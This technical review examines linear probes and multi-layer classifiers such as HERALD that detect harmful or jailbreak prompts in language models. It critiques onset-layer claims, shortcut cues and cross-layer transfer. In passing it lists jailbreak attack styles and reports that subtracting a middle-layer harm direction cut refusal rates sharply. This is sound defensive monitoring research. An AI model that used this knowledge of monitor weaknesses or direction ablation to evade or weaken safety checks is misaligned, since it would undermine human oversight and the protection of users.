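Llorente-Saguer compared max pooling, which keeps each component's largest value across the tokens, with reading only the last token's vector. Suppose a three-token prompt has the vectors (1, 4), (3, 0) and (2, 2). Max pooling gives (3, 4), which is not the vector of any token, and reading the last token gives (2, 2).

Each method can use either the bare prompt or the prompt inside a chat template, the fixed markers that surround a user's message. With the template, the last token is the same marker for every prompt, so its vector is identical at the input and any difference between prompts must come through attention. In the four chat models, reading this last token gave the best detection, with a mean TPR at 1% FPR of 0.908. The last token of the bare prompt gave 0.693, and max pooling over the bare prompt gave 0.813.

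The reading method also changed which layer scored best on the validation prompts.

| Chat model (layers) | Pooled, bare | Last token, bare | Pooled, template | Last token, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (24) | 22 | 14 | 20 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (24) | 22 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (16) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-1B (26) | 19 | 16 | 15 | 15 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, the best layer for the probe was 5 when it read pooled activations from prompts without a template, but 11 when it read the last token of templated prompts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same change moved the best layer from 22 to 12. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each best layer was chosen using only 100 validation prompts and neighbouring layers often scored almost the same. The best layer is also different from the onset layer, which is the first to pass a stated threshold. Even so, a statement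 such as "harm is clearest at a third of the model's depth" needs to specify how the prompts were formatted and read.

The two readings of templated prompts produced harm directions about 73° apart at the same layer. The angle ranged from 63° in Gemma-3-1B to 78° in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Two random directions in a space this large would be close to 90° apart, so the two harm directions have little in common.

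### Removing a direction and fitting a new one

If a model had a single harm direction, removing it should make harm undetectable under every reading method. Llorente-Saguer tested this with a procedure called projection and refit. It subtracts each vector's component along the mean-difference direction $w$,

$$x' = x - (x \cdot w)\,w$$

and then fits a new direction to what remains. With pooled bare prompts, AUROC in the four chat models fell from at least 0.98 to an average of 0.598, and both Qwen models were close to chance. With the last token of templated prompts, it fell from about 0.99 to an average of 0.780. Llorente-Saguer concluded that, for any one reading method, the harm signal is concentrated along one direction.

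This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing $w$ makes the average harmful and harmless vectors coincide for the prompts used in fitting. Any other direction then gives both groups the same average score, so a linear probe can do little to separate them. This would happen even if the signal were spread evenly over hundreds of components, since $w$ would be spread over them too. The last-token result is also uncertain, because the paper reports an AUROC of 0.813 in one place and 0.601 in another for what appears to be the same test on Llama-3.2-1B.

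Llorente-Saguer subtracted the last-token direction from the pooled vectors and fitted a new pooled direction, which worked as well as the original, with AUROC changing by at most 0.02. This is because the last-token direction lies at 73° to the pooled mean difference, so removing it leaves $\sin 73°$, or 0.96, of the mean difference's length. Harm can therefore be decoded from the pooled vectors without the last-token direction. These tests give no reason to favor either direction as the model's own harm direction, and they don't show which one, if either, the model uses.

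### The valley in Qwen2.5

Llorente-Saguer also fitted new directions at every layer, using pooled bare prompts. In the Qwen3.5, Llama and Gemma models, the mean-difference and tuned directions both exceeded an AUROC of 0.92 from the early layers onwards. Probes could produce this pattern by using vocabulary or sentence form, which are available from the start, so the high early scores may not show that harmful intent is represented near the bottom of these models.

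The three Qwen2.5 models had a different profile. Both methods fell below an AUROC of 0.80 across layers 2 to 20 of 24 and recovered near the top. A third method stayed above 0.95 throughout. It scores a prompt by the angle between its vector and a learned direction:

$$s(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} \cdot w\right)$$

Ordinary scores depend on the vector's length, and dividing by $\lVert x \rVert$ removes it. Suppose a harmless prompt has a vector of length 100 at 80° to $w$, and a harmful one has a vector of length 20 at 50°. Their dot products with $w$ are about 17 and 13, so the harmless prompt scores higher even though its angle to $w$ is larger. If length varies for reasons unrelated to harm, the angle can separate harmful from harmless prompts where the dot product does not. This may explain the valley, but Llorente-Saguer did not test it, and the learned directions also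 differed.

The angle-based score indicates that harm remains decodable through most of Qwen2.5's depth, although the first two methods alone might suggest otherwise. Results at the last token of templated prompts support this, with a mean-difference direction reaching 0.990 at layer 12 in the chat model. The dip in scores may also be less uniform than described, because the projection tests list an AUROC of 0.968 for a tuned, pooled direction at layer 12. However, at each model's chosen layer, the angle-based method had a mean TPR at 1% FPR of 0.607 across the 12 models, well below the 0.797 of the tuned directions.

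### Identical endings and unseen phrasings

Kwon's study doesn't concern harm, but it has stricter controls. It tested whether a probe could tell if a sender hoped for appreciation or criticism, using 60 pairs of messages that differed only in their openings. The probe read the final position before the model's reply, so any information that distinguished the two wishes had to reach that position from the opening, through attention.

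A probe could still score well just by detecting a phrase in the openings, such as "be blunt", if that phrase appears in both the training and the test messages. Kwon therefore wrote eight phrasings of each wish, trained the probe on seven pairs and tested it on the eighth, then repeated this until each pair had served as the test. For comparison, Kwon also ran a version in which the openings used distinct vocabulary and no phrasing was held out, so the probe could rely on specific phrases.

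With the leak, the probe was 100% accurate at every layer tested in Qwen2.5-3B, including layer 6 of 36. On unseen phrasings, its accuracy was 74% at layer 6, 76% at layer 11 and 94% at layer 18, so much of the early signal depended on repeated wording. If onset is defined as the first layer where accuracy reaches 90%, it moved from layer 6 or earlier to somewhere between layers 12 and 18.

The remaining 74% is harder to interpret. It is higher than the 56% that the probe reached with shuffled labels in the best of ten attempts at layer 6, and higher than the 48% of a word-based classifier. But a word-based classifier treats "flaws" and "faults" as unrelated, whereas a language model gives them similar vectors from the start. A layer 6 probe could therefore recognise synonyms of the training phrases even if the model did not represent what the sender wants. A classifier trained on the averaged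 input vectors of the words would be a stricter baseline. The 120 messages also used only eight pairs of phrasings, so they amount to far fewer than 120 independent tests.

Kwon also checked whether the probes were detecting only that the sender was asking for something, since messages from senders who wanted criticism contained an instruction and messages from those who wanted appreciation did not. In a variant where both kinds of message contained a request, probes from the middle and later layers of four models were still about 89% to 100% accurate. The word-based classifier's accuracy rose to 69%, because requests to celebrate and requests to criticise use different words.

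### Probing a model before training

Probing an untrained model can also reveal shortcuts. Maruyama and Pace used 39 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, starting with its random initial weights. At each checkpoint, they computed mean-difference directions at layer 15 for seven kinds of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and financial crime, using 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 Alpaca prompts for each direction.

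On unseen prompts from the same sources, AUROC was already around 0.9 near the start of training. A model with random weights can't represent harm, so the probes must have used something in the prompts. A simplified calculation shows how. An untrained model gives each word $v$ a random vector $e_v$, and random vectors with thousands of components are almost at right angles to one another. Suppose the probe averages over tokens, and ignore the changes that the random layers make. A prompt's vector is then $\sum_v f_v e_v$, where $f_v$ is the share of the prompt's words that are $v$. If $p_v^{+}$ and $p_v^{-}$ are the average shares in harmful and harmless prompts, the prompt's score along the mean-difference direction is approximately proportional to

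$$\sum_v f_v\,(p_v^{+} - p_v^{-})$$

The probe treats each word as evidence for or against harm, depending on how much more often the word occurs in harmful training prompts than in harmless ones. This amounts to counting words, and the residual stream can carry the information the probe needs up to layer 15 even if no layer does any useful computation.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy, even with random weights. The rewriting may have introduced new cues. They told the model to rewrite harmful prompts in obscure slang or clinical terms and keep the original length and punctuation, but to rewrite harmless prompts in formal or technical wording, with no instructions about length or punctuation.

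The "bomb" and "bread" prompts of Wang and colleagues gave the clearest result. When each harmful prompt had a harmless counterpart with the same structure, AUROC was near chance in the untrained model and rose over training, roughly as expected if the model were learning about harm. When the harmless prompts were also phrased differently, AUROC was again high at early checkpoints. A probe can therefore use sentence form alone as a shortcut, even without dangerous vocabulary.

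The score of a truthfulness direction fitted to statements about cities started well below its maximum and rose as the model trained. The method therefore doesn't always produce the shortcut, which probably depends on the dataset. Maruyama and Pace varied the amount of training, not depth, so their results don't identify an onset layer. But they do show that, with common harm datasets, a mean-difference direction can score about 0.9 in a model that cannot represent harm.

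### Controls for an onset claim

Five controls can help to separate an early representation of intent from an early shortcut, and each has a blind spot.

| Control | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matched wording | Reliance on alarming words or sentence form | Cues in whatever words still differ |
| Held-out datasets | Quirks of one collection, such as full stops | Quirks that several collections share |
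| Shuffled labels | Overfitting and unlucky splits | Any real difference between the two sets, including shortcuts |
| Bag-of-words baseline | Vocabulary that predicts the label | Synonyms, word order and formatting |
| Untrained model | Cues available without any learning | Word associations learned from ordinary text |

Shuffled labels are the easiest control to misinterpret. Shuffling breaks the labels' links to both harm and full stops, so a probe that detects only full stops would still pass, scoring high on the true labels and at chance on the shuffled ones. A single shuffle can also mislead. Maruyama and Pace repeated the shuffle 20 times and found a mean AUROC of 0.512, but individual results varied widely at later checkpoints.

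A bag-of-words baseline is a classifier that uses the words in a prompt but not their order. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), such a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846, while probes on undamaged models reached 0.958 to 0.973. On those prompts, an AUROC of 0.85 at layer 3 would therefore be no evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary. Other cues are also worth testing. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. A classifier given only text lengths and positions in the conversation had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test.

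How much probes outperform a text-only classifier depends on the test set. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, each test on XSTest used a type of prompt absent from the training data, along with its dangerous counterparts. Probes on four base models reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, and the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. On OR-Bench, which contains toxic requests and alarming but harmless ones, the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts.

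Testing a probe on one new dataset may not be enough to show that it detects intent. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) leaves out each of 13 benchmarks in turn and compares that benchmark's malicious prompts with a shared pool of harmless ones. The shared pool makes the scores easier to compare, but any difference in style between the pool and all 13 benchmarks would remain.

These baselines also affect how researchers should define the onset layer. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.86 at layer 2, 0.88 at layer 6 and 0.93 at layer 10, and a bag-of-words classifier scores 0.85 on the same test prompts. The onset is layer 2 with a fixed threshold of 0.85, but layer 10 if the probe must beat the baseline by at least 0.05.

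## Following harmful prompts through every layer of four models

A probe score from one layer doesn't show whether the signal built up gradually over earlier layers. In *HERALD*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) proposed detecting harmful prompts from their scores at every layer. The full study, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, covers four chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo2-7B and Qwen3-8B. In all four, the average score of harmful prompts rose with depth, while that of harmless prompts stayed near zero. The researchers interpret the rise as a sign that harmful intent emerges gradually across the layers, and they built the HERALD classifier on it.

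### A new direction at every layer

The researchers ran WildGuardMix prompts through each model, recorded the last token's vector at every layer, and fitted a separate harm direction at each one. They used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which adjusts the mean-difference direction for variation among prompts with the same label:

$$v_\ell \propto S_\ell^{-1}\,(\mu_\ell^{+} - \mu_\ell^{-})$$

The bracket is the mean difference, and $S_\ell$ is a matrix that describes how the components vary within each class.

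Suppose the vectors have two components, which vary independently. The harmful average is higher by 2 on the first component and by 1 on the second, and the variances within each class are 4 and 0.25. The mean-difference direction is proportional to (2, 1), so it gives more weight to the first component. LDA divides each difference by the variance, which gives (0.5, 4), so it gives more weight to the second, where the classes overlap less. The class averages are 2.2 standard deviations apart along the LDA direction and 1.2 apart along the mean-difference direction.

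With thousands of components, $S_\ell$ has millions of entries, which are hard to estimate reliably from a limited number of prompts. The researchers therefore blended the estimate with a much simpler matrix, a technique called shrinkage. They then scored each prompt at each layer by its projection:

$$p_\ell = \frac{h_\ell \cdot v_\ell}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert}$$

Because $v_\ell$ has length one, $p_\ell$ is the cosine of the angle between the prompt's vector and the harm direction. It lies between -1 and 1 and doesn't grow just because vectors get longer with depth. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so each prompt becomes a sequence of 32 projections.

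### Onset, monotonicity and curvature

HERALD reduces this sequence to seven numbers. Three of them describe its shape:

- The onset layer is the first layer where the projection exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at the 90th percentile in the training data.
- Monotonicity is the share of steps from one layer to the next in which the projection rises.
- Curvature is the average size of $p_{\ell+1} - 2p_\ell + p_{\ell-1}$, ignoring its sign. It measures how much each step differs from the one before.

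The other four are the final projection, the mean, the total rise from the first layer to the last, and the projection at the onset layer. A neural network with 288 parameters classifies the prompt from these seven numbers.

The table shows two made-up sequences from a six-layer model, with an onset threshold of 0.25.

| | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Projections | 0.02, 0.06, 0.04, 0.20, 0.34, 0.42 | 0.03, -0.01, 0.04, 0.00, 0.05, 0.02 |
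| Onset layer | 5 | None |
| Monotonicity | 4 of 5 steps, or 0.80 | 2 of 5 steps, or 0.40 |
| Curvature | 0.08 | 0.09 |

For the harmful prompt, the steps are 0.04, -0.02, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.08. Successive steps differ by 0.06, 0.18, 0.02 and 0.06, so the curvature is 0.08. The harmless prompt has almost the same curvature because its projections keep moving up and down.

This kind of onset is defined for each prompt, unlike the first layer at which a probe can separate the two classes, but it also depends on a threshold. The researchers found that moving the threshold between the 70th and 95th percentiles changed HERALD's detection scores by less than one point, though the onset layers may still have changed.

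### Three phases, and early onset for jailbreaks

In Llama-3.1-8B, the projections of harmful prompts were near zero up to about layer 8, rose steadily through the middle layers, and ended at about 0.4 or higher. A projection of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of 66° from the harm direction, so most of the vector was still perpendicular to it.

Onset layers varied widely between kinds of harm. The table gives the averages for two models with 32 layers each.

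| Kind of prompt | Onset, Llama-3.1-8B | Onset, OLMo2-7B | Monotonicity, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 7.4 | 5.9 | 0.83 |
| Violence | 9.1 | 8.7 | 0.81 |
| Hate speech | 10.8 | 9.4 | 0.75 |
| Cyberattack | 11.3 | 10.2 | 0.77 |
| Sexual content | 12.7 | 11.9 | 0.72 |
| Direct harmful request | 14.2 | 13.1 | 0.79 |
| Social stereotypes | 19.4 | 21.3 | 0.58 |

Harmless prompts had a monotonicity of 0.49 in Llama, so their projections rose and fell about equally often. Social stereotype prompts were only slightly higher, at 0.58. The researchers suggest that such harms are too diffuse for a single direction to represent.

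Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute the rising curve for jailbreaks to the way these prompts are written, with the harmful intent hidden at the start and revealed later. But they confuse position in the text with depth in the model. The last token can draw on the whole prompt from the first layer onwards, so intent revealed late in the text need not appear in a late layer.

The onset layers also count against the explanation that hidden intent takes more layers to detect, because the onset for jailbreaks came about seven layers earlier than for direct requests. Jailbreaks often contain distinctive wording, such as role-play instructions, which a probe could detect in early layers without detecting intent. Their average onset in Llama also falls within the phase when projections are supposed to be near zero. Either the threshold is low, or jailbreaks don't follow the three phases as closely as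 the average prompt does.

### How well HERALD detects harm

The study measures detection with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags). The score is high only if both are high. The researchers calculated one F1 score for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones, then averaged the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

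They trained HERALD on WildGuardMix and tested it on eight benchmarks. For comparison, they tested four guard models, which are separate language models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Best guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 84.7 | 87.8 |
| WildJailbreak | 95.8 | 94.3 | 98.4 | 92.1 | 96.9 |
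| ToxicChat | 64.9 | 63.6 | 74.6 | 62.7 | 78.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 69.5 | 68.4 | 73.1 | 70.3 | 81.5 |

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* states in its text that HERALD beat every guard model on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, with each of the four models it used. The scores support this only for OLMo2-7B, and the researchers' conference slides limit the claim to that model. WildJailbreak also shares source material with HERALD's training data. On the 412 WildJailbreak prompts least like the training data, HERALD's lead with OLMo2-7B shrank from 1.5 points to 0.9.

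With OLMo2-7B, HERALD trailed the best guard by 4.3 points on ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages, and by 8.4 points on OpenAI Moderation. With the other three models, it trailed by 11 to 16 points. The researchers suspect that harm in these benchmarks depends more on context and that WildGuardMix contains too little text in a similar style. HERALD produced few false alarms on mathematics and code but flagged 3% to 6% of Alpaca's everyday instructions. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreaks also lowered its F1 with Llama from 86.3 to 81.5.

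Two control experiments suggest that part of HERALD's score depends little on harm directions. When the researchers replaced the fitted directions with random ones, F1 was still 77 to 80, so fitting the directions adds about 9 points. When they kept the fitted directions but read only the first token, whose vector can't contain anything about the rest of the prompt, F1 was 79 to 82. Either the opening words of the prompts revealed much about their labels, or the test's baseline score was unexpectedly high.

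### Why the curve can rise

The researchers describe their harm directions as stable, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. They fitted directions on five random splits of the data, each with 80% of the prompts for training, and compared the results at the same layer. The figure measures resampling stability, and it shows that the choice of training prompts made little difference. This test is fairly easy to pass, since two random 80% samples share about 80% of their prompts. It also doesn't show whether the direction at layer 8 resembles the one at layer 24.

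When the harm direction is different at each layer, a prompt's projection onto it can rise even if the prompt's own vector never changes. For example, if the same vector makes an angle of 80° with the harm direction at layer 10 and 60° with the one at layer 11, its projection rises from 0.17 to 0.50. The projection can also rise because the rest of the vector shrinks. A component of 2 along the harm direction gives a projection of 0.2 in a vector of length 10, but 0.4 in a vector of length 5.

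A rising curve could therefore reflect one signal growing stronger, a series of different signals, or a change in unrelated parts of the vector. Applying a fixed direction at every layer would help distinguish these possibilities.

The study also offers a mathematical proposition that assumes much of what it concludes. It assumes, among other things, that the projections of harmful prompts rise with depth on average while those of harmless prompts stay bounded, and it concludes that harmful sequences rise on average and harmless ones stay near zero. After a reviewer objected that this nearly restated the observation, the researchers agreed that they had not derived the pattern from first principles.

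Their revised version assumes instead that the separation between the classes never decreases with depth. They measure separation as the squared gap between the average projections, divided by the variance within each class. This doesn't guarantee a rising curve either. Suppose harmless prompts average 0 at two successive layers, while the harmful average falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and the standard deviation within each class falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The separation rises from 2.25 to 4 even though the harmful projection falls. The proof also keeps the harmless average near zero by treating the harm direction as perpendicular to the difference between the class averages, but a perpendicular direction could not separate the averages at all.

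A removal experiment gives better evidence that the harm directions affect refusal. The researchers took 200 jailbreak prompts that the models normally refused and subtracted the harm direction at the layer where the projection rose most steeply, usually between layers 14 and 18. The refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 61.0% in Llama and from 93.0% to 58.5% in OLMo2. Removing the direction at layer 4 or layer 30 lowered the rate by only 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Refusal in these models therefore depends partly on something along the middle-layer directions. HERALD measures the shape of the whole curve, and this experiment doesn't show that later layers use that shape.

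### Does the path add much to the size of the signal?

Most of HERALD's performance does not depend on the shape of the curve. With OLMo2-7B, the final projection alone gave an average F1 of 87.8, the best single layer gave 88.5, and all seven features gave 89.3. A neural network given every layer's projection but no shape features scored 88.4. The full method helped more on WildJailbreak, raising F1 from 96.3 with the final projection alone to 98.4.

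Adding the onset layer improved F1 by either 0.2 or 0.9 points. The size of the gain is uncertain because the study lists two scores, 89.1 and 88.4, for what appears to be the same classifier without that layer.

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, separated position from movement more systematically. They used nine chat models, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, and seven safety benchmarks. At each layer, they measured in three ways how far the last token's vector lay on the safe or unsafe side of a boundary. They compared its distances to the average safe and unsafe vectors, compared its distances to the nearest training prompts of each class, and scored it with logistic regression. This gave three sequences for each prompt, which they summarised in 39 features of three types:

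- Position features, such as the final value and the share of layers on the unsafe side.
- Drift features, which measure movement towards the unsafe side from one layer to the next.
- Structural features, such as the first layer on the unsafe side and how directly the sequence reached its end point.

Position features alone had an average AUROC of 0.954, and all 39 features together had 0.955. Drift features alone reached 0.900 and structural features alone 0.851. Sim and Park also found that, across 23,481 predictions, adding drift and structural features corrected 108 errors and introduced 62 new ones, a net gain of 46, or 0.20%. These predictions came from repeated tests on nine models and three data splits, so they covered far fewer different prompts.

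Sim and Park found a small exception when they tested the classifiers on three difficult benchmarks, leaving each out of training in turn. At a 5% false-positive rate, adding drift to the position features raised the share of harmful prompts caught from 29.8% to 30.4%. Adding the structural features as well lowered it to 29.1%.

The two studies classify features differently, which makes them look more different than they are. Under Sim and Park's scheme, HERALD's total rise from first layer to last is a position feature. However, Sim and Park's structural features include some that closely resemble HERALD's onset layer and monotonicity, and these added almost nothing to AUROC.

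The changes in the vector between layers do contain information about harm. A neural network given only these changes had an AUROC of 0.945, slightly higher than the best single-layer probe's 0.941. Because the residual stream adds these changes up, a classifier can recover most of the position from them. The summaries of movement add little because the position features already contain most of the same information.

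Combining several layers improves detection, even without describing the path across them. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best single-layer probe caught 68.6% of harmful prompts, while a weighted sum of the logistic regression scores from all layers caught 74.7% and the full set of 39 features caught 75.0%. When Sim and Park left WildJailbreak out of the training data, the best single layer had an AUROC of 0.835 on it, compared with 0.965 for the weighted sum and 0.990 for Geometry-Lite. These results support Mohammad and Bayazıt's finding that detecting jailbreaks benefits particularly from multiple layers, but they give much less support to the idea that the benefit comes from a steady rise.

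### Where single-layer probes perform best

Jiao and colleagues report a much larger gain from combining layers. Their classifier, SIREN, selects the components with the largest probe weights at each layer and gives more influence to layers whose probes performed well. A neural network then classifies the text using the selected components from all layers. On Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probe reached an F1 of about 79, and SIREN scored about 8 points higher.

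Combining layers may not account for the whole gain. The single-layer probes were linear, whereas SIREN's neural network had 14 million trainable parameters and could use nonlinear patterns. To isolate the benefit of additional layers, researchers would need to train a comparable neural network on one layer. HERALD's gain over the best single layer was only about one F1 point, and Geometry-Lite's was 0.014 in AUROC.

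The single-layer results also differ on which depth works best. Jiao and colleagues found that probes performed best in the middle layers and worse at the last one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who developed *NeuroBreak*, a visual tool for analysing jailbreaks, instead found higher accuracy in the later layers of a 32-layer Llama-3 model. Accuracy was lowest in the early layers, at 76%, exceeded 90% after layer 15 and peaked at 93% in layer 28.

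The disagreement is smaller than the two peaks suggest. Zhang and colleagues tested their probes on 400 prompts, so the rise from 90% to 93% amounts to 12 prompts. Their result is better described as a plateau that begins near the middle of the model than as a clear peak at layer 28. The findings still differ in the last layers, and several features of the experiments could explain why.

One difference between the studies is in their labels. Jiao and colleagues labeled both prompts and replies by whether their content was harmful. Zhang and colleagues used the jailbreak prompts in the SALAD-Bench dataset. Since all of these prompts seek harmful answers, the labels probably record whether each attack succeeded. A probe that predicts whether the model will comply may perform best near the output, even if the harmfulness of the request is clearest in earlier layers. A jailbreak can also weaken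 the harm signal in later layers, as the film script did in Phi-3.

The choice of tokens could have a similar effect. Jiao and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens. They suggest that the final layers turn general meaning back into predictions of the next word. For most tokens in a prompt, the next word has little to do with harm, so averaging would weaken the signal in these layers. Zhang and colleagues read only the last token, where the next word is the start of the model's reply. Whether that reply begins with a refusal is closely related to harm, so the signal could stay strong through the final layers. Neither study tested this explanation by comparing both methods on the same prompts.

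The metrics differ too. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on how common each class is. An accuracy of 76% is well above chance if the classes are equal in size, but if 76% of prompts belong to one class, a classifier can achieve it by always predicting that class. Jiao and colleagues report an F1 score that gives both classes equal weight. Accuracy and F1 can therefore peak at different layers even for the same probes.

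Some of the variation remains when the data, reading position and metric are the same. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports F1 scores for HERALD when it is given only the early, middle or late third of the layers. The late third scored slightly higher than the middle third in Llama (84.9 compared with 84.2) and OLMo2 (88.0 compared with 87.1), but lower in Mistral (83.8 compared with 84.7).

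Sim and Park found similar differences between model families when they compared each model's last layer with the layer that performed best on validation prompts. The last layer's AUROC was about 0.015 lower in the three Gemma models and at most 0.005 lower in the Llama and Qwen models. Which layer did better also depended on the test prompts. On the three most difficult benchmarks, the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.888, compared with 0.875 for the layer that had performed best on validation prompts.

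## Testing a probe from one layer on all the others

The rising curves in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* come from directions refitted at each layer. Finding out whether any one direction lasts requires a cross-layer matrix, which tests each layer's probe on all the others. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) computed such matrices for five open chat models. Their probes predicted jailbreak success rather than harmful intent, but their matrices are the closest available.

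### Five models and 10,800 jailbreak attempts

Kirch and colleagues took 300 harmful requests and rewrote each one using 35 kinds of attack. These included replacing letters with digits, asking the model to play an immoral character, and asking for the answer as a Wikipedia article. With the original wording, this gave 36 versions of each request, or 10,800 prompts. They then used an automatic grader to assess whether each model's answer fulfilled the request.

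The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 4.8% in Llama-3.2-3B to 35.9% in Ministral-8B. The researchers balanced the data so that half the prompts were successes, which left about 1,000 prompts for Llama-3.2-3B and 5,700 for Ministral-8B. They trained probes on the last token's vector for 80% of these prompts and tested them on the rest, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

The probes transferred well to nearby layers, and their accuracy declined smoothly with distance. They did better on layers after their own than on layers before it. The table shows the results across pairs of different layers for linear probes and a small neural network with eight hidden units.

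| Model (layers) | Mean accuracy, linear | Mean accuracy, network | Pairs above 80%, linear | Pairs above 80%, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B (28) | 59.3% | 60.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | 60.6% | 61.8% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | 64.8% | 64.9% | 9.5% | 14.8% |
| Ministral-8B (36) | 66.5% | 67.6% | 16.6% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28) | 54.3% | 57.2% | 0% | 0.6% |

Kirch and colleagues concluded that nonlinear probes transfer better. In Ministral-8B, the small network raised mean accuracy by only 1.1 points, though it nearly doubled the share of layer pairs above 80%. A small gain can have that effect if many pairs lie just below the cut-off. Nonlinearity alone doesn't explain the gain, because a third type of probe, a small transformer, was also nonlinear and averaged lower than the linear probes in four of the five models.

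The 80% cut-off may also make Gemma-7B look worse than it is. Even a linear probe trained on the average of all its layers was only 77% accurate, so a transferred probe had little chance of reaching 80%. The amount of training data doesn't explain how the models rank. Qwen2.5-7B had more than twice as many training prompts as Llama-3.2-3B, yet its probes transferred worst.

### Why early probes do better on later layers

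A simple explanation for the asymmetry is that the residual stream can carry information written by layer 10 forward to layer 25, but can't carry information written by layer 20 back to layer 10.

Suppose that at layer 10, the average vectors for successful and failed jailbreaks differ by 2 along one direction, and that the vectors vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Layer 20 adds a difference of 2 along a second direction, perpendicular to the first. The probe from layer 10 uses only the first difference, which hasn't changed, so its AUROC is 0.92 at both layers. The best probe at layer 25 uses both differences and reaches 0.98. When applied at layer 10, it picks up only the first difference, along with noise from the second direction, and its AUROC falls to 0.84.

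The two probes are 45° apart in both directions of transfer. The scores differ because the classes are further apart at layer 25. Any signal that strengthens with depth would have the same effect, even if its direction also rotated. Kirch and colleagues found that probes tested at their own layer became slightly more accurate with depth, so a strengthening signal probably accounts for some of the asymmetry.

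*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* uses a correction that would help here. It converts each AUROC into a separation between the classes,

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses the function $\Phi$ in the earlier formula. Dividing the transferred probe's $d'$ by that of a probe trained at the test layer gives the share of the available separation that the old probe keeps. In the example, this share is 71% in both directions, so the asymmetry disappears.

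Persistence also can't fully explain the results, because accuracy declined as the distance between layers grew. If later layers only added new information and left the old untouched, an early probe would score equally well at every later layer, as in the example. Later layers may cancel part of the early signal or add unrelated variation along the same direction.

Kirch and colleagues measured accuracy rather than AUROC, so some of the decline may come from shifted decision thresholds. Their matrices may understate how well the transferred probes still rank the prompts.

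The labels limit what the matrices show about harmful intent, because all 10,800 prompts are harmful requests. A probe could do well by detecting the kinds of attack that tend to work on a given model, since every kind appeared in both the training and the test prompts. When the researchers left one kind of attack out of training at a time, the average accuracy of linear probes on the omitted attacks ranged from 41% in Qwen2.5-7B to 79% in Ministral-8B. The signal that persists from layer to layer may therefore partly reflect the format of the attack.

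### How fast directions turn

The angle between two probes doesn't depend on a threshold, so it offers a separate way to measure how probes change with depth. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, measured it for directions related to risk-taking in four chat models. They built most of these directions from contrasting texts, such as instructions to take risks and instructions to avoid them. They then compared each direction with its versions at other middle layers.

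The cosine fell from about 0.5 at a distance of two layers to nearly the level of random directions at eight. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.01. The fall is roughly what we would expect if the direction turned steadily, since halving the cosine every two layers would reduce it to $0.5^4$, or about 0.06, after eight.

To build the study's one unusually steady direction, the researchers asked the model to write answers in the role of a bold risk-taker and averaged the activations over those answers. Most of the other directions came from the last token of a prompt. Averaging over many tokens may remove whatever is specific to one position, so the steadiness could be due more to the method than to the concept.

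Directions for self-harm appear to change more gradually across layers. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) computed mean-difference directions for social media posts about self-harm in four chat models, using two datasets. The average cosine similarity was 0.76 to 0.92 between directions at neighbouring layers, and 0.14 to 0.38 between directions in the first and last thirds of each model.

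Those long-distance cosines are higher than they would be if the direction turned steadily from layer to layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cosine between directions in neighbouring layers averaged 0.86 on one dataset. The first and last thirds of the model's 28 layers are about 19 layers apart on average, so steady turning would give a cosine of about $0.86^{19}$, or 0.06, but the measured value was 0.22. Seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset show a similar excess. Part of the early direction may survive while the rest changes.

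A low cosine can also result from estimation error, because two noisy estimates of the same direction may point far apart. *Geometric Evolution Maps* tests for this across 17 concepts and 29 base models. In the layers around a peak in a concept's separability, the concept's direction at the first layer had an average cosine of only 0.285 with its direction at the last. Estimation error alone would have left a cosine of about 0.97, so it explains very little of the change.

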